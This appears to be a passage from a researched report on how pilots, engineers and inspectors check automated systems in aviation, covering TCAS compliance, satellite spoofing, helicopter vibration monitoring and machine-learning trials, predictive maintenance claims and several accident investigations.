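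The same summary reports that pilots did not follow 15% of instructions. *TCAS RA Survey*, a more detailed account, instead reports that 15% of pilots who had received an instruction had been involved in at least one that the crew did not follow. Since some pilots had received three or more instructions in the five years, the share of instructions not followed was probably lower. Even 15% is well below what the radar data suggest. Pilots may forget or excuse their own lapses, and many who responded weakly or late may believe that they followed the instruction.

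Seeing the other aircraft is also a poor explanation for pilots' responses at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to spot. Above about 29,000 feet, 20 of 28 responses to a climb instruction were too weak by the strict method. Opposite responses to climb instructions were more common at low altitude, with six of 11 below about 3,000 feet, where a visual sighting is a more likely reason.

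Simulator results depend just as much on how compliance is measured. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a simulated stream of traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. The pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each instruction's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs.

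*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that 122 flights crossed the same European airspace on an average day with TCAS out of service, so their crews had no TCAS instructions to follow.

### When satellite positions are false

Interference with satellite navigation tests a different skill, the crew's ability to doubt the navigation system. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Airline crews have encountered both in recent years, particularly near conflict zones.

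Jamming is usually easier to recognise than spoofing. The crew receives a message that the satellite position is lost, and the FMS continues with the inertial system and any ground beacons it can receive. Spoofing can leave a normal-looking position on the map. The crew may see the aircraft's symbol jump sideways, the clock change or the satellite and inertial positions disagree. If the false position drifts slowly, there may be no obvious sign.

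The inertial system needs no outside signals, but its error grows during the flight. If it drifts by one nautical mile per hour, a three-mile difference from the satellite position is normal after three hours, but a 30-mile difference is strong evidence of spoofing. Pilots can therefore use the inertial system to detect a large false shift but not a small one. On some aircraft, satellite data continually correct the inertial position, so a false signal may already have affected both positions.

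Ground beacons are a better check within their range. A controller can also help if the radar measures the aircraft's position independently. Some controllers' displays instead use the position the aircraft broadcasts, which comes from its satellite receiver and will contain the same error.

#### False terrain warnings

Spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings, because the warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If the false position is inside a mountain, the crew may hear an order to pull up while cruising over the sea. At 35,000 feet they can reject the warning because no mountain is that high. In cloud near an airport, they may be unable to tell in time that it is false.

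Repeated false warnings could make crews slower to respond to a real one, just as student pilots complied less with a simulated traffic alert when it was often wrong. However, an unnecessary climb wastes only fuel and a few minutes, while ignoring a true warning can destroy the aircraft. A crew close to the ground should therefore climb unless they have clear, separate evidence that the warning is false, even if the last five warnings were false. Switching off the map-based warnings stops their false alarms but also removes much of the advance notice of real terrain.

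Incident reports can show where interference occurs and what pilots saw, but they are a weak guide to how well crews make these checks, because a crew that never notices a false position can't report it. Airlines could learn more from their flight recordings by measuring how long crews took to first respond after the satellite and inertial positions began to diverge.

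## The service record of health monitoring and predictive maintenance

Operators of large North Sea helicopters began recording vibration from gearboxes and rotors in the early 1990s, so engineers have been checking the resulting alerts for more than three decades. According to EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-03* (2022), a helicopter's rotors and drive system can have more than a hundred critical parts, and the failure of any one can be catastrophic.

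Accidents with technical causes became less frequent at about the same time. *Offshore Helicopter Safety Review 2014 UK CAA*, a summary of a review by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), quotes the regulator as calling the fall "coincident and consistent with" the introduction of health monitoring. Unlike most evidence on health monitoring, this concerns safety, but it is only a before-and-after comparison. It can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of better gearboxes or maintenance, or show how much the engineers who reviewed the alerts contributed.

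### From vibration to an alert

A sensor on a gearbox casing picks up vibration from many gears and shafts. To isolate one shaft's vibration, the software averages the signal over many turns of that shaft. Vibration that repeats on every turn remains, while random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of turns. Averaging 100 turns therefore cuts the noise to a tenth.

The software then reduces the averaged signal to a few numbers called condition indicators. One measures vibration at the shaft's rotation frequency. This vibration increases if the shaft is out of balance. Others measure the vibration of meshing gear teeth, or sharp knocks that may come from a damaged tooth. Conventional systems are rule-based automation that raises an alert when an indicator passes its limit.

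The UK CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018) describes three kinds of vibration limit that operators can use: fixed, based on the whole fleet, or learned from the individual helicopter. A fleet limit may miss a change in an unusually quiet gearbox. An individual limit is better at catching that change but may treat a gearbox that was faulty from the start as normal.

The shape of the trend can help an engineer judge what caused an alert. A sudden step often follows maintenance, erratic spikes suggest a bad sensor or cable, and a steady rise may mean that a part is wearing out. Mechanics can also swap the left and right sensors. If the odd reading moves with the sensor, the gearbox is probably sound.

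If the cause is still unclear, the engineer can put the part on close monitoring, which usually means downloading its data at least every 10 flight hours. The normal limit is 25 hours without a successful download. Close monitoring gives engineers time to watch a slow fault develop, but the UK CAA warns that some fatigue failures may be detectable only a few hours before they happen.

### Detected faults and expected false alarms

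A review in the mid-1990s found that health monitoring systems could detect about 70% of the failure modes that had occurred on the parts they were designed to monitor. The UK CAA now treats 70% as the minimum. Because the figure is a share of the kinds of failure on monitored parts, it doesn't mean that engineers prevented 70% of all failures.

The same guidance sets a target of no more than one alert leading to maintenance per 50 flight hours. It also sets a target of "no more than 5% of all Alerts becoming Alarms". It defines an alarm as an alert that leads to required maintenance, so the second target, taken literally, would limit useful detections as well as wasted work, though the aim is presumably to limit the latter. Either way, the regulator expects engineers to dismiss most alerts, so it is important that they dismiss the right ones.

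In 2002, health monitoring missed a large crack in a Super Puma's gearbox. The crack was in a bevel pinion, a gear that helps turn the drive through an angle. Several indicators had changed, but none had triggered an alert. Mechanics removed the gearbox only because a smaller crack happened to release a metal fragment, which set off a separate warning. The missed crack led the regulator to look for a better method.

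### Two trials of machine learning

The UK CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes what followed. GE Aviation built a machine-learning system and tried it on Bristow Helicopters' Super Pumas in 2006 and 2008, alongside the existing threshold system. The developers had too few known faults to train a model to recognise each kind, so they modelled normal vibration instead:

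p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x)

Here x is a set of up to eight indicators from one recording, each N is a bell curve in several dimensions, and the weights w add up to 1. A low p(x) means the combination is unusual, even if every indicator is within its own limit. The developers removed bell curves that seemed to describe faulty data, so that old faults would not count as normal.

On stored data, the system marked the cracked pinion as abnormal about 40 hours before mechanics had removed the gearbox. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew about the crack, and finding it was a main reason for the project. The trials on aircraft in service were a harder test:

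| Trial and system | Flight hours | Alerts | Alerts per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, existing system | 9,951 | 1,381 | 0.139 |
| 2006, machine learning | 9,951 | 1,484 | 0.149 |
| 2008, existing system | 11,096 | 1,749 | 0.158 |
| 2008, machine learning | 11,096 | 1,509 | 0.136 |
| 2008, machine learning with a stricter limit | 11,096 | 587 | 0.053 |

GE Aviation calculated the last row afterwards. The stricter limit would have removed over 60% of the machine-learning alerts while keeping alerts in 14 of the 15 example cases from the later period. The existing system's 2008 total does not include the effect of a new filter, so its users may have seen fewer alerts than the table shows.

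The UK CAA concluded that machine learning improved fault detection and reduced false alerts. The alert totals alone can't support the second conclusion, because nobody established how many alerts were false. The case histories are more informative, although GE Aviation chose them as examples. In six of the 15 cases from 2006, machine learning identified a fault that the existing system had not. Five of these faults were in the monitoring equipment, and the sixth was a possible gearbox fault. In another case, the existing system led inspectors to damaged tail-rotor bearings, but the machine-learning system raised no alert. The developers then added a model for shaft vibration, which raised an alert on the same data.

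The trials also used a generous definition of a correct alert, which required only that the operator decide maintenance was necessary or that the data return to normal after the work. Bristow asked for reports on the condition of the gearboxes it had removed, but received none during either trial. The trials therefore show that machine learning can draw attention to unusual data and faulty sensors, but they do not give its detection rate for cracked gears, and they did not measure safety.

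#### Repeated alerts

In the 2006 trial, most machine-learning alerts came from a few helicopters with persistent problems. The system already had a filter against isolated bad readings, which required at least three of the last four readings to be abnormal. If each reading from a healthy part has an independent 5% chance of looking abnormal, the chance for any four readings is:

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005

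That is about one in 2,000. But readings from a damaged cable are not independent, so the same false alarm can continue for weeks. The filter also needs at least three abnormal readings before it raises an alert, which could be too slow for a fault that develops within a few hours. Repairing sensors promptly is better because it removes false alarms without delaying real ones.

### What the engineers added

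Inspection has confirmed some alerts. Aerossurance's *HUMS Vibration Health Monitoring Success* describes a 2015 Australian report in which an alert led to the discovery of a main-rotor damper worn beyond its limits. In the Bristow trials, mechanics found worn tail-rotor bearings after alerts from both systems, and the alerts stopped once they replaced the bearings.

Engineers also avoided some unnecessary work. In November 2006, the existing system raised alerts on an accessory gearbox for most of the month. Bristow monitored the gearbox closely instead of removing it, and the readings fell again. The review did not always prevent such work. Bristow removed another accessory gearbox in April 2007 after a brief spike, although the readings had already returned to normal. A shorted sensor cable also led to needless work on a tail rotor.

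These examples don't show whether the engineers' judgement was better than a simple rule, such as removing a part after a set number of alerts. Testing that would require a record of how many alerts engineers dismissed and how many of those later proved real, which the trials' results don't include. In 2008, GE Aviation's analysts also screened the alerts and sent Bristow a daily report of those to follow up. This reduced Bristow's workload but added another human judgement before alerts reached the mechanics, and nobody measured how many faults the analysts missed.

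### A warning that came too late

On 27 December 2016, the monitoring system on a Sikorsky S-92A recorded abnormal vibration from a failing bearing in the tail-rotor controls. An engineer in Aberdeen downloaded the data that night and noticed an anomaly, but did not identify the readings that had exceeded their limits. The helicopter returned to service without further investigation. The next day it lost yaw control while landing on a North Sea platform and spun about 180 degrees before stopping near the edge, but nobody was hurt.

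*Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, attributes the missed readings partly to human limitations and partly to the software's display. The software had an undocumented fault in how it showed data, and maintenance staff did not always use the viewing method the manufacturer recommended. According to AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018), a second organisation also reviewed the data, but only after the bearing had failed.

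The helicopter had recorded further warnings on its first flight of 28 December, but staff were not due to download them until it returned to Aberdeen. The AAIB recommended near-real-time analysis, with any exceedance available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. EASA declined to require this, arguing that monitoring was not reliable enough for cockpit warnings that would make a crew land immediately, which can itself be dangerous over the sea. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately limited its minimum requirement to the time on the ground, and rated EASA's response "Not Adequate".

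The AAIB has the better argument on this point, because a false alarm before take-off could strand passengers on a platform but would not force a crew to ditch a sound helicopter. In this accident, the crew could have received a warning before the later flights.

Delay will matter more as operators rely more on monitoring. EASA distinguishes supplementary monitoring, where other safeguards already control the risk, from monitoring that supports an airworthiness decision or replaces an inspection. Its *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) replaced the earlier guidance and covers both uses. If monitoring replaces an inspection and staff overlook a warning, there may be no later check to catch the problem.

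#### Who has to act

The UK CAA requires maintenance staff to have direct access to the monitoring data because they are responsible for releasing the aircraft. The rule is sensible, but staff may still need an outside analyst to notice an unusual reading and a manufacturer to explain it. An operator can keep each from waiting for the others by naming one person who must decide before the next flight. If no answer has arrived by then, that person must either ground the aircraft or release it on the available evidence.

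Airlines have a similar problem with data. The consultancy BCG reported in 2020 that manufacturers held records from many aircraft, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing enough detail between airlines. An airline may therefore receive an alert but be unable to examine the failures it is based on. The manufacturer may not learn what the airline's mechanics found.

### Airline engines and components

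BCG considered engine monitoring the main success of AI in airline maintenance. One manufacturer usually supplies most of an engine's data and does much of the repair work, so it can compare predictions with what mechanics find. The rest of the aircraft contains hundreds of interconnected parts from many manufacturers. Most of these parts, especially the expensive ones, fail too rarely within one fleet for an airline to test predictions about them. One airline tried a failure algorithm on hundreds of components and could validate the predictions only for coffee makers.

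BCG's evidence is from 2020, and more recent systems may do better. To judge an airline deployment from 2025 or 2026, readers would need to know the number of aircraft, the periods compared and the outcome measured. These details may be easier to find in industry reports, which Pavlyuk and Alomar acknowledge may document real deployments better than the academic papers in their review.

Even a well-documented reduction in delays would not show that dangerous failures had become less common. In 2025, BCG reported that airlines' average maintenance delays and their maintenance-related cancellations per thousand departures had both grown two- to threefold since the start of the pandemic, but asserted that this did not affect operational safety. If that is right, delays can change greatly while safety stays the same. Changes this large also make simple before-and-after comparisons risky, since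 an airline's record might improve after it installs new software only because spare parts have become easier to get.

#### The claim of a 35–40% reduction

NBAA's February 2026 article on predictive maintenance credited the technology with 35–40% fewer unscheduled maintenance events and a rise in dispatch reliability from 97.5% to 99.2%. Dispatch reliability is the share of departures that avoid a significant technical delay or cancellation.

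The figures come from a quotation by Suresh Narayanan, chief executive of the maintenance company Jets MRO. He referred to "data" from aircraft with comprehensive monitoring, but the article does not name a study, a fleet or a comparison period. The same figures appear on an undated marketing page, iFactory's *AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft*, which applies them to airline and cargo fleets and also names no study. One may have copied the other, or both may have used an older source, so the repetition does not count as independent confirmation.

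The claim would be hard to interpret even with a named fleet. Aircraft with comprehensive monitoring may be newer than those without it. Unscheduled work can also fall while total work rises. Suppose a fleet has 100 unplanned part removals a year. After the operator installs a prediction system, mechanics replace 60 parts early, 38 of which would soon have failed. Unplanned removals fall by 38%, to 62, but total removals rise to 122.

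The figure is therefore one company's statement about disruption. It can't support a general claim about predictive maintenance, and it gives no evidence about safety or the value of human review.

### Removed parts with no fault

BCG reported that some airlines' maintenance costs rose sharply when they acted on manufacturers' alerts. False alarms led mechanics to remove more parts in which workshops then found no fault. The airlines also needed more spares and kept aircraft on the ground longer overnight.

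An alert can be correct even when no fault is found in the removed part. In the Bristow trials, both systems raised alerts on an oil-cooler fan. Mechanics replaced the fan and the vibration returned to normal, but an examination found no defect in the fan or its bearings. There was evidence that the fan had been rubbing against its casing, perhaps because an overtight metal band had distorted it. The systems had probably detected a real problem outside the fan. Workshop tests can also miss an intermittent fault.

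Airlines should record what the workshop tested and whether the original symptom returned after the replacement. If it did not return, the replacement or other work done at the same time may have fixed it. The share of removals with no fault found does not measure missed faults, so an engineer can lower it by rejecting more alerts, including alerts about real faults.

### When a removal hides the answer

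Suppose a model predicts that 20 pumps will fail within 100 flight hours, and mechanics replace all of them the next day. Nobody can then observe how many would have failed. An operator that counts every removal as a prevented failure will report 20 correct predictions, even if all 20 pumps would have lasted another year.

Inspecting a removed pump in the workshop can help show whether the alert was justified. Heavy wear supports the alert and a pump in good condition counts against it, although neither shows exactly how long the pump would have lasted. Running some removed pumps on a test rig would measure that more directly. For helicopter gearboxes, the UK CAA recommends tests with deliberately damaged parts, which can safely show whether monitoring detects a known fault. But parts damaged in a workshop may not vibrate like parts whose damage developed in service.

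An operator could also run a new model for a while without showing its predictions to engineers. Mechanics would continue their normal programme, and the operator would compare the predictions with what the mechanics found. This prevents the model from influencing the decisions used to judge it. However, someone has to be able to see and act on a prediction that suggests a dangerous failure, so the method suits cabin fans better than rotor bearings.

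### When decisions become training data

Engineers' past decisions are a convenient source of training labels, but they can be wrong. Suppose engineers receive 100 alerts caused by real faults and dismiss 20 of them. Their records will label those 20 faults "healthy", and a model trained on the records may learn to ignore similar faults. If developers test the model against the same kind of records, repeating the engineers' mistakes will raise its score, and detecting a fault they missed will count as an error.

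Faults that never triggered an alert add to the problem, because nobody opens the part and it is also recorded as healthy. The new model and the engineer may then overlook the same faults, so using both adds less, and their frequent agreement would be easy to mistake for accuracy.

Developers can avoid the need for fault labels by modelling normal data, as GE Aviation did, but the model still depends partly on past decisions. GE's training data contained unknown faults, so engineers had to judge how much of it was bad. They set this at 8%, instead of the usual 1% or 2%, because so many sensors had been faulty. The UK CAA suggests that faulty training data may explain why the model missed the damaged tail-rotor bearings in 2006.

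The existing rule-based system had a similar weakness. After investigating an alert, engineers normally reset the baseline using recent readings. If they had wrongly dismissed a fault, the reset could include the fault's vibration in the baseline and prevent another alert.

Developers can limit these errors by recording whether each label came from an inspection or only from an engineer's decision. They should then test the model on parts that someone has opened and examined, including some whose alerts were dismissed and some that never triggered an alert.

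## Accident investigations

Maintenance records rarely show what an engineer looked at before dismissing an alert. After an accident, investigators try to work this out from flight recorders, paperwork and interviews, and can sometimes reconstruct a failed check second by second.

In seven well-documented cases from 1989 to 2015, people checked machines, parts or each other's work. None of the cases involved machine learning. Four involved flights with rule-based automation, and one involved a helicopter with a magnetic detector for metal particles. The other two involved inspections, one of an engine part and one of a colleague's repair, done without automated advice.

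### A wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines 965, a Boeing 757, was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia. The controller offered the crew a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the planned runway 01. The flight was late, and the pilots agreed to the change in a four-second exchange. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, and in that time the pilots had to find the new chart, set up the flight management system (FMS) and lose height, according to Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian report.

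The new approach used a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart marked with the letter R. One of the pilots typed R into the FMS, which listed 12 beacons with that letter, nearest first. The pilot chose the top one, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, about 132 miles from Cali. The Colombian government had given both beacons the letter R, but the database could store only one of them under R. The crew did not know that they could call up Rozo only by typing its full name.

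The pilots had evidence that could have revealed the mistake. In simulator tests, entering R made the map show a dashed line running east-northeast, while Cali lay to the south. The airline also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before the FMS followed a new course, but this crew did neither. Pilots traditionally identify a beacon by its frequency and Morse code signal, but that check would not have helped because Rozo and Romeo had the same frequency and the same letter.

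The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute while still descending. The error was harder to understand because the captain had earlier set a course direct to Cali, which removed all the waypoints in between from the FMS display. These included Tulua, the beacon where the approach began, and he kept trying to find it on the FMS after the aircraft had passed it. When the pilots finally turned back towards the runway, a mountain was in the way. The ground-proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the voice recording ended, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

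The crew responded to the warning with full power and a steep climb, but did not retract the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. An initial study found that retracting them one second after starting the climb could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact. Investigators couldn't reproduce the manoeuvre precisely enough in Boeing's simulator to know whether the aircraft would have cleared the mountain.

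Aeronautica Civil blamed the crew for planning poorly, using automation inadequately, losing track of the terrain, and failing to abandon the approach or go back to basic radio navigation. It listed the disappearing waypoints and the mismatched names only as contributing factors, though they arguably deserve more weight. The airline had already used a similar accident at Kathmandu to teach its pilots about over-reliance on the FMS, and the investigators concluded that such warnings may not change what pilots do at critical moments. A database that accepted the letter on the chart would have prevented this error without relying on anyone's memory.

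Nobody outside the cockpit could catch the error either. Cali had no radar, so the controller depended on the crew's position reports. He thought one of the captain's requests made no sense, but his English was too limited for him to question it.

### A missing digit in Sydney

A controller with radar changed the outcome of AirAsia X flight 223, an Airbus A330 that left Sydney for Kuala Lumpur on 10 March 2015. At the gate, the captain entered the aircraft's starting position from a sign outside the window and left out a zero. The longitude became 15°19.8′ east instead of 151°9.8′ east, a position off Cape Town, 11,000 kilometres away. *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2016) examines, one by one, the several chances the pilots had to notice the error before take-off.

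| Check or warning | Could it reveal the error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to realign the inertial system | Yes | It probably appeared, but it looked like a routine prompt |
| First officer's review of the entries | Yes | The first officer did not notice the wrong longitude |
| Route distance and fuel against the paper plan | No, because neither figure depended on the starting position | The figures matched |
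| Satellite status page | Not at that stage, because the system had not yet rejected the satellite signal | The page showed high accuracy |
| Inertial positions against the FMS position | Probably not, because all of them could share the error | The positions probably agreed |
| Main heading displays against the standby compass | Yes | The pilots said "check" without reading out the values |
| Airport and departure route on the map | Yes, in the right display mode | The pilots probably skipped this check or used the wrong mode or range |
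| Chimes around engine start and during taxi | Only as a sign that something was wrong | The crew recalled no message with them and continued |

The pilots therefore saw a lot of agreement that was useless as a check. The satellite page misled them most, because both took it as proof that they had set up the system correctly.

The standby compass was the best independent check. An inertial system works out true heading, measured from the geographic North Pole, and converts it to magnetic heading using the local magnetic variation, the angle between true and magnetic north:

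magnetic heading = true heading − variation (counting east as positive)

The magnetic variation was about 12.6° east in Sydney but 23.6° west at the false position. The runway's magnetic heading was 155°, so its true heading was about 167.6°. With the wrong variation, the system would calculate a magnetic heading of 167.6° + 23.6°, or about 191°. The flight recorder showed 193° on the take-off roll. The main displays all agreed because they took their heading from the inertial units. The standby compass sensed the Earth's magnetic field directly and should have shown close to 155°, but it was small and the pilots seldom used it.

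Just after take-off, the aircraft gave a terrain warning. The captain could see in daylight that there was no terrain ahead and told the first officer to ignore it. This human check was sound because the view outside did not depend on the false position. But the warning probably distracted the pilots from the autopilot, which was following the wrong heading and then turned left towards the departure path of the parallel runway.

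A controller noticed the turn on radar and asked the crew about it, while another aircraft waited on the parallel runway. He then asked for the standby compass reading, which was 180° and matched the radar. The main displays showed 220°. The first officer later tried to fix the problem by switching off two of the three inertial units, which also disabled the autopilot. Air traffic control, which the captain said had in many ways "saved the day", helped the crew land in Melbourne, where the visibility was better than in Sydney.

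The ATSB found that the crew had not fully carried out the heading check and had probably skipped the position checks or done them incorrectly. It also noted that Airbus had released an upgrade in 2013 that made the manual entry unnecessary and corrected any error in it. Airbus recommended the upgrade but did not require it, and this aircraft did not have it.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

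Automation acted on a pilot's mistake at Cali and Sydney, but it was right before the midair collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* notes that the night was clear, both aircraft had the TCAS collision-avoidance system, and the crews saw each other.

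TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend, but a Swiss controller working alone told the Tupolev's crew to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew said, "It says 'climb'", and another answered, "He is guiding us down", according to the cockpit transcript in the appendices from the BFU, Germany's accident investigator. Both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, more than 1,000 feet below where they had started. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) puts the death toll at 71.

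The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller. The disagreement showed that one instruction was wrong, but the crew had less than a minute to work out which, and they wrongly followed the controller. The decisive fact was that TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft, so the 757 was probably descending. The controller did not take this into account. Seeing the 757 did little to help the crew, because it is hard to judge from an aircraft's lights at night how far away it is or whether it is descending.

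The BFU criticised the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, more than anyone else. It also found that the international rules on responding to collision warnings were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Clear rules would have helped more than closer checking. When pilots have no time to weigh two instructions, they need to know beforehand which one has priority, and current guidance is to follow TCAS.

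TCAS deserves priority in a close encounter because it coordinates its instructions with the other aircraft's system. That reason does not justify pilots trusting machines over people in general. An FMS that has accepted the wrong beacon, for example, has no comparable advantage.

### The dives on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data and inertial units began sending false values. These units supply other systems with the aircraft's speed, altitude, movement and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing can stall. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack values by pitching the nose down, as ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains.

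The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. FlightGlobal reported that a milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

The pilots couldn't have prevented the first dive by checking the command, because it took effect without their approval and was over almost as soon as they could react. One of the autopilots had disconnected when the false values began, but this showed only that something was wrong. The ATSB established that the other two air-data units were still working correctly, so the aircraft had good data on board. The flight control computers were supposed to filter out the false values, but some got through.

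The pilots regained control after both dives, diverted to Learmonth on the Australian coast and landed there about an hour later. The ATSB noted that they had flown the diversion carefully. It is difficult to say how much worse the dives would have been without the pilots, since the first command ended by itself. But the computers had twice acted on false data and might do so again, so somebody had to land the aircraft safely.

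Accident counts tend to include most of the harm that pilots do but little of the harm they prevent. Qantas 72 appears as one accident with many injuries, although its pilots landed the plane with 315 people aboard after a computer failure. If a crew recovers before anyone is hurt, the flight may not appear at all.

### A metal particle in a gearbox

Maintenance staff usually have more time than pilots, but their evidence can be harder to interpret. On 25 March 2009, mechanics found a metal particle on a magnetic detector in the main gearbox of G-REDL, a Super Puma helicopter that Bond Helicopters operated over the North Sea. These detectors catch fragments that gears and bearings shed into the oil. The mechanics needed to know where the particle had come from and whether it meant a part was failing.

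In response to the find, the helicopter's operator planned to replace the gearbox with one from another helicopter, according to IMechE's *Crash helicopter's gearbox 'failed' with tragic consequences*. But the gearbox was still in use on 1 April, 36 flying hours after the find, when one of its gears broke. The main rotor separated from the helicopter, and all 16 people on board died.

Britain's AAIB found that, because of the actions taken after the particle was discovered, nobody recognised it as a sign that the gear was deteriorating. Its *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) adds that the existing detection methods gave no further indication after 25 March. The gearbox also contained a ring of magnets that made particles less likely to reach the detector, so the lack of further indications was less reassuring than it could have seemed.

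How much an absence should reassure an engineer depends on the chance that a failing gear would have produced another particle by then. Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the gear is failing. If a failing gear would trigger the detector again 95% of the time, a clean detector reduces that chance to about 1%. If it would do so only 30% of the time, the chance is still:

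(0.20 × 0.70)/(0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 15%

These figures are invented, but they show why an engineer needs to know how often a detector misses faults before relying on the absence of an alert.

The health-monitoring system recorded the last evidence, metal chips, about three minutes before the gear failed, but it was not designed to show this to the pilots. The first officer radioed that the helicopter was serviceable 17 seconds before the oil-pressure warning came on, according to AAIB (2009). With three minutes' warning, the pilots might have been able to descend towards the sea before the failure, though perhaps not to land on it.

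The same kind of warning had revealed the cracked Super Puma gearbox in 2002. After the G-REDL accident, EASA required gearbox inspections for particles and a modification to make detection more likely. The AAIB judged these measures adequate. FlightGlobal reported that the AAIB had also asked EASA to strengthen maintenance procedures so that staff would correctly identify the type of particle.

### Cracks that got past inspectors

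On 19 July 1989, a fan disk burst in the tail engine of United Airlines 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed while landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died. The other 185 survived in large part because of the crew, another benefit that accident counts leave out.

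The disk burst because of a fatigue crack that inspectors at United's engine overhaul shop had missed. They used a dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light, and had to find and recognise the glow without any automated aid that could have misled them.

In *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that the probable cause was that United's inspection and quality-control procedures took too little account of human limitations. This finding is more useful than simply blaming a careless inspector, because it makes the airline responsible for knowing how often its inspectors miss cracks. Sandia's later trial showed how high that rate can be, although the parts and methods were different.

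A similar failure occurred in 1996, when a fan hub broke in an engine of Delta Air Lines 1288. The NTSB found that Delta's dye inspection had missed a crack it should have been able to detect. The NTSB considered whether inspectors had been less vigilant because they did not expect to find a crack, and noted that they had no formal way to make sure they had searched the whole part. An effect of expectation would fit laboratory findings on rare defects, but one accident cannot show how much it contributed.

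#### An indication marked "paint"

The accident that most closely parallels the use of an AI inspection aid is United Airlines Flight 1175, on which a fan blade broke in 2018. Its hollow blades had undergone thermal acoustic imaging, which vibrates a blade and uses an infrared camera to look for the heat a crack produces. According to the NTSB (2021), the images from both 2010 and 2015 showed an indication where the blade later cracked, and an inspector annotated the 2015 indication "paint".

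The imaging system had detected signs of the crack, but an inspector dismissed them. The crack began on the wall of the cavity inside the blade, so the inspector couldn't have checked for it by looking at the outside. An inspector who can overrule a machine-learning aid could make the same mistake, even if the aid marked every crack.

### An inspector who was also training

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest 5481, a Beech 1900D turboprop, crashed just after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. A mechanic had recently tightened the cables of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, using only some of the steps in the manual. Aerossurance's *Incorrectly Rigged B1900D N233YV, Air Midwest Flight 5481* explains that this accidentally reduced the elevator's nose-down movement to about half of what it should have been.

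A quality inspector was supposed to catch such errors. That night, he was also giving the mechanic on-the-job training, because the mechanic had never done this task on a Beech 1900D. Both believed they could skip the rest of the procedure if they were only tightening the cables. The NTSB found that the manual did not allow this. One of the skipped steps would probably have revealed the error, according to AIN (2007).

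The inspector was formally independent of the mechanic. NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control Caused Fatal Airliner Crash in Charlotte, North Carolina* explains that they had different employers. But once the inspector had agreed to the shortened procedure, he was unlikely to find fault with it. The Sun Journal reported that he was also training someone else and doing other jobs, and that he did not see much of the work.

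Staffing made a proper check less likely. Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Mis-rigging Mishap* reports that five of the six mechanics on duty had worked there for less than eight weeks, and none had completed training for this maintenance check. The foreman gave training duties to the inspector routinely, not just that night.

The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff Air Midwest Flight 5481* gives the probable cause as an incorrect cable adjustment combined with too much weight towards the tail, which made it harder to keep the nose down. The inspector's failure to catch this adjustment was a contributing factor. Investigators also criticised the airline's weight calculations and the average passenger weights that the FAA assumed. The pilots' weight check was therefore also weak, because a correct calculation based on unrealistic weights can wrongly indicate that the aircraft is in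 balance.

### Different causes need different remedies

"Human error" would be a poor description of what these cases have in common. The checks failed for several reasons, and most of the cases involved more than one:

| Case | Main weakness in the check | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| American 965 | Too little time | The crew did not verify the new course |
| AirAsia X 223 | Checks not fully performed | Other checks relied on the same wrong position or couldn't reveal it |
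| Überlingen | Conflicting evidence not understood | Little time and ambiguous rules |
| Qantas 72 | No time to stop the first command | The pilots recovered afterwards |
| G-REDL | Evidence not understood | No further sign until the final flight |
| United 232 | Crack not noticed | Procedures that expected too much of inspectors |
| Air Midwest 5481 | Check not fully performed | The inspector shared the mechanic's mistaken belief |

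In most of the failed checks, some useful independent evidence existed, but people did not look at it, recognise it or know what to do about it. AirAsia's pilots, for example, had a compass that could have revealed their error. A complete lack of independent evidence was not the main problem in any of the failed checks, though it nearly was in the last days of G-REDL. Adding another display would therefore not be enough.

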